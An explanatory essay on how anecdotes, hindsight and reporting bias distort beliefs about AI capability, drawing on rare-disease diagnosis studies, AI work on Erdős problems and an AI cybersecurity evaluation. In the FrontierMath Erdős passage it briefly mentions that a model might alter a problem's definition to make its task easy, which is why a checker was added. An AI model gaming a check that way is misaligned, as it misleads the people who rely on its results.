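# How anecdotes and hindsight distort public beliefs about AI capability

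## What a claim about AI capability can mean

People form beliefs about artificial intelligence (AI) largely from stories. A chatbot names an illness that a family's doctors had missed, a programmer watches an AI agent redo a year of engineering in an hour, or a lawyer files a brief and learns that a chatbot made up the cases in it. Each story implies a capability claim, which is a statement about what an AI system can do, how often it does it, or how well it does it compared with something else. Even accurate stories can mislead, because a series of successes makes the technology look better than it is and a series of failures makes it look worse. One source of error is hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more foreseeable after learning it, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s. Another is generalizing from a single case, a problem physicians have faced for much longer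 in deciding how much they can learn from one patient.

Claims about AI capability usually leave out most of the details needed to check them. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, reduced claims about AI in mathematics to a template: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research tasks, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Two people can interpret each "some" so differently that they are no longer disagreeing about the same thing.

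The sentence "AI can diagnose rare diseases" has the same blanks. A rare disease affects fewer than one person in 2,000. More than 7,000 such diseases have been described in the medical literature, and patients wait four to eight years on average for a diagnosis, according to Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*. Many teams have tried using large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to diagnose them. Their results support or undercut the sentence depending on which of three claims the speaker means.

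### One sentence, three claims

At its weakest, a claim that AI can do something means that an AI system has done it at least once. One case is enough, if somebody checked it. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes a good candidate. Researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI gave an OpenAI model the clinical and genetic records of 376 patients whose cases specialists had failed to solve. One of them, Kyra, had begun to lose muscle strength at nine. The model's output pointed the team to a damaged gene, experts reviewed the lead, and Kyra learned the name of her disease at 27. The team counted a finding as a diagnosis only after a certified laboratory had confirmed it.

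Even a claim as small as "AI has found a diagnosis" needs precise wording, because the model proposed explanations and physicians made the diagnoses. Other clinicians had already made seven of the study's 18 diagnoses, but these were missing from the records the team reviewed. In all 18 cases, then, the model helped find a diagnosis that was not in the file, but in at most 11 was it a diagnosis that nobody had made.

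A rate claim gives the share of attempts that succeed on a defined set of tasks. It needs a denominator that counts every attempt, including failures. Here that is 376, and the rate is 4.8%. The rate varies by patient group, with 10 successes in 100 cases among people with neurodevelopmental conditions and 2 in 200 among sudden unexplained deaths of children. Specialists had already been unable to diagnose any of these cases, so a low rate is unsurprising. *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* (Shyr, Cassini and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o on 90 similarly difficult cases, and its list of suggestions contained the exact diagnosis in 13.3% of them.

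Other studies report far higher figures. Nguyen and colleagues pooled 15 studies and found that AI systems ranked the correct disease first in 43.3% of cases, though they rated every pooled result at high risk of bias. The figure was 52.0% on one widely used collection of cases and 21.7% on another that held more of the very rarest diseases. A single system, DeepRare, ranged from 29% to 73% across seven collections. *RareLens* (2026) reports a specialised system that placed the correct disease among its first five suggestions in 79.6% of cases at the first visit, and in 96.1% once follow-up test results were available. A reporter could honestly cite a figure as low as 1% or as high as 96%. Each figure depends on the system, the patients, the information supplied and the scoring rule, and means little without all four.

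A comparative claim is that a system does better, faster or more cheaply than a person, another system or an earlier method. To support it, the competitor must have attempted the same cases under fair conditions. DeepRare, described in *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (*Nature*, 2026), joins language models to more than 40 specialised tools. Labmedica's *AI Model Outperforms Clinicians in Rare Disease Detection* reported that DeepRare's first answer was correct in 64.4% of cases, against 54.6% for physicians.

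*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a different claim, that physicians do better with a model than without one. The study randomly assigned physicians to search the internet with or without help from its model, RaDaR. Among the 76 who finished, those with the model got 49.4% of diagnoses right, compared with 28.0% for those without it. The two groups had scored about the same before getting help. The physicians with RaDaR also gave high confidence to 65.9% of their wrong answers, compared with 27.1% in the other group. A system can do better than the alternative and still be wrong most of the time. ChatGPT-4o got 13.3% of diagnoses right in a group of 90 patients, compared with 5.6% for past clinical review of the same patients, but it missed the other 78.

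In ordinary speech, "can" suggests more than one success. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) separates claims that a capability is absent, partially present or robustly present. One verified success shows that a capability isn't absent, while one failure shows only that it isn't perfect, which almost nobody claims. The capability could still be robust, because even a robust system sometimes fails. Most real disputes are about capabilities between absence and perfection, and a single success or failure does little to resolve them.

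### One result is a sample

A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, usually choosing each piece at random according to probabilities it computes from the preceding text, so the same question can get different answers. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation in agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with software tools, using 60,000 runs on 500 programming tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single try. With five tries per task, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. Small early differences grew because each step builds on the last, and the variation remained even when the model was set to always pick the most likely next piece.

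If every task had the same 34.4% chance of being solved, five independent tries would solve 1 − 0.656⁵, or 88%, of the tasks at least once, and 0.344⁵, or about 0.5%, every time. The measured figures are much closer together, so the agent must solve some tasks nearly always, others nearly never, and the rest only on some tries. An anecdote about a task in this last group may describe a success or a failure, depending on which run the person happened to watch. The group can be large. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that of 24 tasks an agent passed at least once in five runs, it passed only 12 every time. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 and then 0.10 on the same task. Some results vary less. When the Boston team tried its method on 51 cases with known answers, two runs both found the right gene and variant in 48.

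How well a model performs also depends on the information a person gives it. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) varied several parts of an agent's set-up on four tasks, and the information supplied about the task affected scores more than the choice of model did. RaDaR, a system that diagnoses diseases from medical records, was tested on records from one Beijing hospital. It found the right disease in 66.9% of cases when it read the full text, but in only 35.1% when it received a coded list of symptoms. Two doctors who tried it, one pasting in the whole file and the other typing a few symptoms, could reasonably form opposite opinions of it.

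Results also depend on the scaffold, the software, tools and instructions around a model that let it work on a task. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes an experiment by Lewis (2026) that kept the model fixed and changed only how the scaffold managed the model's working text. Complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. The paper's own experiment ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning job. The typical spread between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings, and comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. With one model, the job cost 8 cents a run through one agent and $1.86 through another.

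A model can solve more problems when more money is spent on attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a model solved 2 of 68 open mathematical problems on a budget of $300 per problem, and had solved 5 after more than $220,000 of further attempts.

New model versions appear quickly enough that old failures are poor evidence of what AI can do now. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Gupta, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 176 cases from the television series *House M.D.* Their accuracy ranged from 16.5% to 38.6%, and the newer generations did better. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2025) reported that older software built for rare diseases still beat language models, and its title was a fair summary when it appeared. By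 June 2026, Chen and colleagues had reported that RaDaR beat such software on the Reese team's own set of 5,213 cases. Anyone who still cites the Reese paper's title as a fact about AI is making the same mistake as someone who cites a single success.

Capability can still be measured, but only indirectly. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that even a benchmark score, the result on a fixed set of test tasks, is an inference about capability that rests on assumptions, though developers often present it as a direct measurement. One remembered conversation with a chatbot supports a much weaker inference.

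### How far a story should move a belief

An anecdote is a report of one or a few cases, with no record of how anyone chose them. It can be true, and the witness can be reliable. Kyra's diagnosis is real. In the study, it is one of 18 successes in 376 attempts, so a reader can judge how much it shows about the model. Told without those numbers, it becomes an anecdote, and it would sound the same whether the model had solved every case or only hers.

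Medical testing supplies a way to say how much a piece of evidence is worth. A test's sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags. Its specificity is the share of non-cases it correctly leaves alone. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, so for a positive test result it equals sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). The ratio acts on odds, the chance that something is so against the chance that it is not:

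posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. A patient with a 10% chance of having the disease has prior odds, meaning odds before the evidence, of 1 to 9. A positive result multiplies these by 9, which gives posterior odds, meaning odds after the evidence, of 1 to 1, or a 50% chance. Among 1,000 such patients, the test flags 90 of the 100 who are ill and 90 of the 900 who are not, so half the alarms are false. If the disease affects one person in 2,000 and everybody is tested, the same positive result means a chance of illness of only about 1 in 220. So a list of correct answers cannot show how far to trust the next answer. The Boston researchers did not measure the workload from false leads, and without a count of those leads, nobody can work out how much a suggestion from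 their model should raise a physician's confidence.

The same rule applies to stories. Suppose someone wonders whether a chatbot solves half of all hard diagnostic cases or only one in twenty. If they pick one case in advance and the chatbot solves it, the likelihood ratio is 0.50 / 0.05 = 10, which is strong evidence for the higher rate. Suppose instead that 1,000 patients each try their own case and those who succeed post about it. At least one success is practically certain at either rate, so the likelihood ratio for seeing a success story is about 1, and the story should not change the person's belief. A failure story is no more informative, because even a chatbot that solves half the cases would fail about 500 of the 1,000 patients. The number of success posts, about 50 or about 500, would help distinguish the two rates, but only for a reader who knew how many people had tried. If the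 claim is only that some system can solve a hard case, however, the same success story is close to decisive, since a verified success cannot happen if no system ever succeeds.

### From an event to a public belief

The Boston study shows how an event becomes a belief. Researchers tried the model on 376 cases, and 18 had an outcome worth telling. They published both numbers, and the 376 was left out only when others retold the story. ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) reported that experts had made the final diagnoses, but it opened by saying that researchers ran the genetic data of 18 patients through the model, which sounds like 18 out of 18. Local radio stations posted the same syndicated item, *Doctors Used AI To Diagnose 18 Kids With Rare Diseases* (BIG 95.5, 2026; KLVI AM 560, 2026), so one study could look like several reports. *The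 Independent* ran the headline "18 children had illnesses so rare doctors were stumped. AI gave them answers". On the health-information forum HIFA, Najeeb (2026) asked for the full citation, and the moderator had to look for the paper because the article didn't link to it.

Next, a reader generalises from 18 patients to "AI can diagnose rare diseases", usually without choosing among the three claims. The last step is comparison. "Doctors were stumped" implies that AI outperformed doctors, but the study had no comparison group. Some of the doctors had also looked at these patients before researchers had linked the relevant genes to any disease. Dismissals of AI follow the same steps. Someone posts a chatbot's absurd error, others repeat it without the prompt or the version, and readers conclude that AI cannot do the job. The implied comparison is with a doctor who never errs.

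Hindsight can affect anyone who knows how a case turned out. In one of the Boston cases, the model connected poor-quality readings on chromosome 22 with a child's heart, immune and psychiatric problems, and suggested that a stretch of DNA was missing, which later sequencing confirmed. When the case is written up afterwards, every clue seems to point to that diagnosis, and the earlier doctors look slower than they were. To critics, a problem can look easy once a machine has solved it. Someone who has read the answer may also put the question to a model again, and knowing the answer can influence which clues they mention.

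## How failures drop out of the record

The Boston researchers published the number of cases they had tried, but most people who try an AI system on a hard problem keep no count. They tell their friends if it works and forget it if it doesn't. This is reporting bias, the tendency for some results, usually successes, to become public more often than others. It can distort the record even when every story in it is true.

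### Enough attempts will produce a success

Suppose a system succeeds in a share p of attempts, and people make N attempts that don't affect one another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all N fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A system that works once in a thousand tries is useless to nearly everyone who tries it. But if 1,000 people each try it once, the chance that at least one of them has a success to report is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. With 5,000 people, it is 99.3%.

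In practice, repeated tries at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, as they did for the programming agent described earlier, and when they do, the formula overstates the chance of a success. The formula fits better when many people each bring a different problem, as the public does with chatbots.

The same arithmetic determines how much we can learn about a model from a success story. The table compares a weak model that solves 0.1% of hard cases with a strong one that solves 5%. It gives each model's chance of producing at least one success and the likelihood ratio between the two.

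| People trying | Weak model | Strong model | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% | 50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 40% | 40 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 99.4% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 63% | nearly 100% | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | nearly 100% | 1.01 |

A success story from a single try points firmly to the strong model, while one from a crowd of 5,000 barely distinguishes the two.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports a test in which two models tried to write working attacks using known flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, succeeded 181 times. "An AI has written a working attack on Firefox's JavaScript engine" is true of both models, so a reader needs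 the counts to tell them apart.

Carlini and colleagues also gave an unusually full account of what one success cost. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw would let an attacker remotely crash any OpenBSD machine that answers over TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols. The run that found it cost under $50, but Anthropic had made a thousand runs through the same scaffold, for a total of just under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

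Estimates of what it costs to find such a flaw should therefore start from $20,000. But charging the whole sum to one flaw would overstate the cost, because the thousand runs also produced several dozen other findings. If that means three dozen, the search cost about $550 per finding, and the OpenBSD crash was the most serious of them. Critics later showed that small, cheap models could spot some of the flaws Anthropic had reported, but they had pointed those models at the relevant code, which left out the search that most of the money paid for.

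The public record of this work was also missing successes. When the post appeared in April 2026, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, and Anthropic withheld their details so that attackers could not use them. Outsiders could read detailed descriptions of three flaws but had to take the thousands of others on trust.

### How publicity changes the odds

A large number of attempts guarantees that some success exists. How common success looks depends on what people choose to make public. Say that a share a of successes become public, and a share b of failures. Out of all attempts, pa are successes that people hear about and (1 − p)b are failures that people hear about. So the share of successes among the public results is

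pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose a system succeeds 2% of the time, and half of its successes become public but only one in 200 of its failures does. In 10,000 attempts, it succeeds 200 times and fails 9,800 times, so 100 successes and 49 failures become public. Anyone counting only the public results would find a success rate of 67% (100 of 149) instead of the true 2%.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The public odds of success equal the true odds multiplied by a/b. Here the true odds are 1 to 49 and a success is 100 times as likely as a failure to become public, so the public odds are 100 to 49. Anyone who knew a/b could divide the public odds by it to recover the true odds, but almost nobody knows it. If no failures become public, successes make up 100% of public cases whatever the true rate is.

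Medicine is one of the few fields where researchers have measured how often failures go unpublished. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register its trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and submit the results, so the agency has a record of trials that never reached a journal. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared that record with the published papers for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 3 were published as negative, and 11 were published in papers that presented the outcome as positive.

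Here p is 51%, a is 97% and b is 39%, so the formula gives a public success rate of 73%. Doctors reading the journals saw a rate of 94%, because of the 11 papers that described a disappointing trial as a success. Unpublished trials and favourable write-ups each accounted for about half of the gap between 51% and 94%.

When Turner and colleagues combined the FDA's data on antidepressants, including the unpublished trials, every drug still did better than a placebo, but the journals had overstated the benefit by about a third. AI success stories could similarly exaggerate a real capability, so finding bias in them does not show that the capability is fake.

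### Patients on stage and lawyers in court

Companies that sell AI deliberately choose which user stories to promote. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI had a cancer patient on stage to describe how ChatGPT had helped her understand her diagnosis. Her account can be accurate and still not show how often such help occurs. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about a serious illness, and it gives decisive help to one in 10,000 of them and seriously misleads one in 1,000. The company could then choose a speaker from the 100 people the chatbot helped, and would have little reason to invite any of the 1,000 it misled.

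Patients, as well as companies, influence which cases become public. People whose chatbot suggested a rare disease have more reason to post about it if a doctor confirms the diagnosis than if a blood test comes back normal. Those with normal results may not even think of the episode as a failure of AI.

For some uses of AI, failures are more likely than successes to become public. A court may reprimand a lawyer by name for filing a brief that cites invented cases, and reporters like to write about such rulings, but a lawyer whose chatbot helped with a sound brief has no reason to mention it and perhaps a reason not to. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It shows that the problem is real and widespread, but not what share of AI-assisted briefs contain invented cases, because nobody counts those briefs.

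Selective publicity can make a reliable tool look unreliable. In an invented example, 99% of AI-assisted briefs are fine, and one good brief in 10,000 becomes a public story, compared with one bad brief in five. Out of 10,000 briefs, about one success and 20 failures would become public. About 95% of the briefs a newspaper reader saw covered would be failures, even though only 1% of all the briefs were bad.

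A determined critic can also find a failure by making many attempts. If a model gets 2% of simple sums wrong, someone who asks it 200 has a 98% chance of seeing at least one error. A screenshot of that error proves that the model makes such mistakes but, like a success story told without the number of attempts, doesn't show how often. Readers who distrust company demonstrations often don't apply the same distrust to these screenshots.

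People who have heard enough selected stories of AI failure also stop checking whether the models have improved. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians who had dismissed AI models as too error-prone to be useful. After AI programs did unexpectedly well on problems from the Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, some of these mathematicians began to experiment with the models. They were surprised to find that the models could help with new research, sometimes doing in a day what once took weeks. Their earlier opinion may have been fair to earlier models, but they could not have learned from old failure stories when it stopped being true.

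### Counting the attempts on Erdős's problems

Mathematicians have worked harder than most to add the missing failures to the record. Much of that work concerns the questions of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996 and left many hundreds of unsolved problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists 1,217 of them on a website, and 652 were still open in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Some are famous, while others had received so little attention that they took only modest effort to solve once somebody tried. A claim that AI has solved an Erdős problem can therefore describe a major result or a minor one.

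An OpenAI executive announced AI solutions to several Erdős problems, but these turned out to be in the literature already. Three months later, in January 2026, Neel Somani used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 281, which Terence Tao thought was perhaps the least ambiguous case so far of an AI solving an open problem. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* was a rare news report that also mentioned the failures, adding in its headline that most attempts still fail.

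In a post, Tao (2026) described two filters that keep many AI failures from reaching the public. People and companies have little incentive to report that a tool got nowhere with a problem, and such reports are less likely to go viral than reports of success. The effects of the two filters multiply. If successes are 10 times as likely as failures to be reported, and a reported success is 10 times as likely to spread as a reported failure, then a success is 100 times as likely as a failure to reach the public.

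Tao was drawing attention to *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a log that Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven set up to record leading models' attempts on open problems, including failures. Tao read the log as showing a success rate of one or two percent on Erdős problems. With more than 600 problems open, that still meant roughly 6 to 13 solutions, nearly all to easier problems. Tao considered this number impressive, but not yet a sign that the typical Erdős problem was within reach.

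The log also guards against the kind of rewriting that Turner and colleagues found in the antidepressant papers. Its "solved" status means only that a model claimed a solution. Reviewers then add labels such as "incorrect", "trivial", "known" for an answer that reproduces an existing result, and "technicality" for one that satisfies the wording of a problem but misses its point. Only "accepted" means that somebody has verified the solution. Counting "solved" entries would therefore give a very different success rate from counting "accepted" ones.

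Even in careful work, the number of successes can shrink on closer inspection. Adamczewski and Bloom describe how Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI system on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had by then translated into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. The system resolved nine, or 2.5%. Some of the nine were parts or variants of the same problem, so they came from seven problems, four of which the system had unambiguously resolved.

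Far more impressive results followed. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that on 20 May an unreleased OpenAI model produced a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, an important and famous conjecture that Erdős made in 1946. On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented what the company called a selection of ten results on problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. OpenAI put the cost of each at under $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that the announcement did not say how many other problems OpenAI had spent $2,000 on without getting a result. Unlike in the OpenBSD case, the total was not given.

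Tao raised the general problem in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Besides reporting bias, he complained that announcements often leave out the number of attempts, the computing used, the amount of human guidance, and how much of the answer was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom sorted these into four shortcomings (reporting bias, costs, human scaffolding and contamination) and added a fifth, that nobody had systematically compared different models on the same problems. When a company announced a solution, outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether its model was special or whether other models could have done the same months earlier.

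To address this, they built a benchmark called FrontierMath Erdős with the research group Epoch AI. Bloom picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, looking for the hardest and most interesting, and all five models attempted the same list. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a Lean proof or disproof without human help or internet access. A separate program then checked that the model had proved exactly the required statement, since a model might alter a definition to make its task easy. Because every conjecture was open, no model could have memorised an answer.

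GPT-6 Astra, a then-unreleased OpenAI model, solved 2 of the 68, or 3%. It disproved one conjecture at a cost of $218 and proved another at a cost of $247. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

Readers can easily infer too much from those zeros. A model that could solve 4.3% of such problems would still have a 5% chance of solving none of 68, because 0.957⁶⁸ is about 0.05. A model with GPT-6 Astra's measured rate would score zero about 13% of the time. Having to write proofs in Lean also puts the models at a disadvantage. The proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but a Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the prose version could cite. In some of the failed attempts, the model may have found a proof but been unable to write it in Lean, and Adamczewski and Bloom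 warn that the scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

Later, less systematic attempts with larger budgets brought the total to five solved problems, and they show how much the choice of anecdote matters. Epoch AI published the outcome of every attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, once for $47. It solved problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each, and 172 attempts on the unsolved problems failed. The headline "AI disproves an Erdős conjecture for $47" would have been accurate, but the average cost per solved problem, counting all the attempts, was more than $44,000.

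Another controlled test from the same summer gave a very different impression. The First Proof project asks mathematicians for research problems they have solved but whose solutions are not online. The organisers ran four AI systems on its second batch of ten problems, and thirty expert referees graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

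In mid-2026 one could truthfully say that AI solved 3% of research problems or 70% of them. Most of the difference comes from the problems. First Proof's were known to have short solutions, while specialists had failed for decades to solve Bloom's. The scoring also matters. First Proof's referees accepted ordinary prose, and a problem counted towards the 70% if any one of the four systems solved it. On its own, OpenAI's model answered five of the ten correctly.

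### How quickly a controlled score ages

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, produced by an unreleased model. This time the company also disclosed that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. That figure appeared in ordinary news coverage, including The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), which put it directly under the headline. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study on how to publish the work.

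The release therefore covered about 9% of the problems attempted. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that, by OpenAI's account, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases in another 27%, so full solutions were about 6% of the problems attempted. Leech and colleagues called this rate "insanely impressive" but noted that it was far below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. Within four days of the release, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for work at the frontier of mathematics. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results.

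OpenAI's computing figure still left out failed attempts. The company said that the average result had used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful chatbot setting, but that average covered only problems that yielded a result. The model tried nearly 11 problems for each one on the published list, so if the other attempts used as much, it spent about 32 hours of computing per listed problem. That is still remarkably little computing for research mathematics. OpenAI told reporters that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), but it published its prompts for only ten of them. Outsiders could check the proofs, but for most of the results they had to rely on OpenAI's word about how little human guidance the model had received.

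By 29 October, soon after the release, Epoch AI's list showed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, many of them by OpenAI's model. All 68 had been open in August. This 25% isn't directly comparable to the September score of 3%, because it includes solutions by anyone, at any cost and after any number of tries. But a reader who took the September score as a measure of what AI could do in mathematics was badly out of date in less than two months.

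Results on First Proof also improved quickly. First Proof (2026) tested five systems on ten new problems in early October. ProofCouncil, a scaffold built around an OpenAI model, answered nine correctly, up from seven in the previous batch, and its cost fell from $3,200 to $1,888. The OpenAI model alone went from five to seven, and its cost fell from $117 to $36. With only ten problems per batch, a gain of two could partly be luck or an easier set, though the lower costs are harder to explain that way. Together, the five systems solved all ten problems. However, graders found major errors in every answer submitted by a system built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. A person using AI on these problems in October 2026 could therefore have seen anything from nine correct answers to none, depending on the system.

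The 3% is still the correct result for one version of GPT-6 Astra, given one attempt and $300 per problem. Tao's one or two percent was a fair summary of the tools people had in January, and he had even written "not yet". But these scores no longer show what current models can do, and they became outdated faster than most people revise an opinion. A sceptic who still quotes the January figure is describing models that few mathematicians now use.

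The benchmark's scores will become harder to interpret as models solve more of its problems. Once somebody publishes a solution, it can enter the training data of later models, which might then reproduce it from memory. Epoch AI therefore plans to drop the problems that were solved before a model's training data ends and compare models on the rest. After October, that leaves 51 of the original 68. A model that solved many of the others failed on these, so they are probably the hardest. A new model could be much better than GPT-6 Astra and still score close to zero on them.

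## How a few stories become a general belief

Readers of the news about OpenAI's October mathematics release were given the denominator, which most stories about AI leave out. They could still draw the wrong conclusion by forgetting that number or assuming a machine that can do this mathematics must be able to do much else.

### Stories last longer in memory than numbers

Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, told people about imaginary products and asked them to guess whether a randomly chosen review of each was positive. Before guessing, participants saw a statistic summarising many reviews for one product and a story, which was a single review with descriptive details, for another. The three economists report, in a summary republished by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, that among 984 people the statistic moved guesses by about 20 percentage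 points and the story by about 18. A day later, the statistic's effect had shrunk to about 5 points and the story's to about 12.

Participants used the statistic when they had just read it, but later forgot it. The economists think stories are easier to remember because they have distinctive details, while numbers are easy to confuse with one another. When the economists added context to the statistics, people remembered them better, and stories lost their advantage when people had seen many similar ones. Someone who reads about the Boston study may remember Kyra a week later, but not how many patients the model could not help.

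People can also know the general figure, or base rate, but give it too little weight once they have a vivid case in front of them. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. In *Involved but Inaccurate* (Freling, Saini and Yang, 2014), 293 people chose between two car insurance policies for a long trip abroad, one favoured by customer ratings and the other by a colleague's experience. Participants relied more on the colleague's story when the researchers raised the stakes by making them feel more vulnerable, and less when the researchers raised the stakes in other ways.

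Statistics often persuade people more than anecdotes do. Allen and Preiss (1997) combined 15 investigations and found statistical evidence slightly more persuasive than narrative, with a correlation of 0.101, which means the type of evidence accounted for about 1% of the variation in persuasion. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, reviewed 61 papers and found that the more persuasive type depends on how emotionally engaged the audience is. Anecdotes had more influence when the threat was severe, when the issue concerned health, or when it affected the audience personally, and statistics had more influence in the opposite cases.

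If the same pattern holds for AI, saying how many times a system was tried should help readers more in an article about mathematics than in one about diagnosis. Sick readers are the most likely to be swayed by a story about a chatbot that found a rare disease or missed a cancer.

Journalists often illustrate an issue with an ordinary person, whom communication researchers call an exemplar. *Effects of popular exemplars in television news* (2012) reports that ordinary people in the news influence viewers more than other speakers do, partly because viewers find them trustworthy and similar to themselves. But in *The effect of popular exemplars and expert account base-rate information*, about a thousand people watched an invented television report about public opinion, and figures presented by experts changed their impressions more than interviews with ordinary people did. Reporters therefore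 have reason to include the figures, even if many viewers will forget them by the next day.

### From one feat to general ability

If a student solves a hard calculus problem, we can safely assume that they can add fractions. Human skills cluster because advanced skills build on simpler ones, and ability and schooling improve many skills together. Designers of school tests rely on this. In their models, each person has a level of ability and each question a level of difficulty, and the chance of a right answer rises with ability and falls with difficulty.

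Suppose strong students get a hard question right 60% of the time and weak students 5%. Strong students are then 12 times as likely to get it right. If the figures for an easy question are 99% and 80%, a right answer is little evidence of ability, but weak students are 20 times as likely to get it wrong. With people, then, it makes sense to be impressed when they get a hard question right and worried when they get an easy one wrong.

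AI skill is much less even than human skill. Early versions of ChatGPT passed a business school exam but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) traces the term "jagged technological frontier" to a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which GPT-4 did well on some tasks and badly on others that looked similar. Management consultants who used it on a task beyond its abilities did worse than they would have without it. People don't expect a calculator to write letters, even though its skills are more uneven still, but a chatbot talks like a person, so they expect its skills to go together as a person's do. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected this of an AI even after seeing evidence that its abilities didn't go together.

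*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) tested how seeing one answer from a language model changes people's expectations of it. Participants estimated how likely the model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 of these judgments, on questions from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate, so they don't treat every success as a sign of general ability. Failures had more effect than successes, with a program trained on the judgments putting the chance of a revision at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

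Generalising in this way can make a better model less useful than a worse one. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve multivariable problems will trust it with single-variable ones and get wrong answers. Something similar happened with Llama 2, which correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a puzzle about a soccer team. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, but it failed.

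To measure the effect, the researchers used their trained program to stand in for human judgment and compared its expectations with the actual answers of eight models. How confident a user needs to be depends on the cost of mistakes. If a wrong answer costs α times as much as a right answer gains, and b is the chance that the answer is right, using the model pays only when

b > α(1 − b), or b > α / (1 + α)

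With α = 1, the user needs to be more than 50% confident, and with α = 99, more than 99%. Of the eight models, GPT-4 matched expectations best at the 50% threshold and worst at the 99% threshold. The gap at 99% was small, though, with GPT-4 scoring 0.379 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the best model 0.392. In a small side test, participants predicted other people's answers better than AI answers. This fits the idea that the habit works for predicting people, though the test covered only two subjects.

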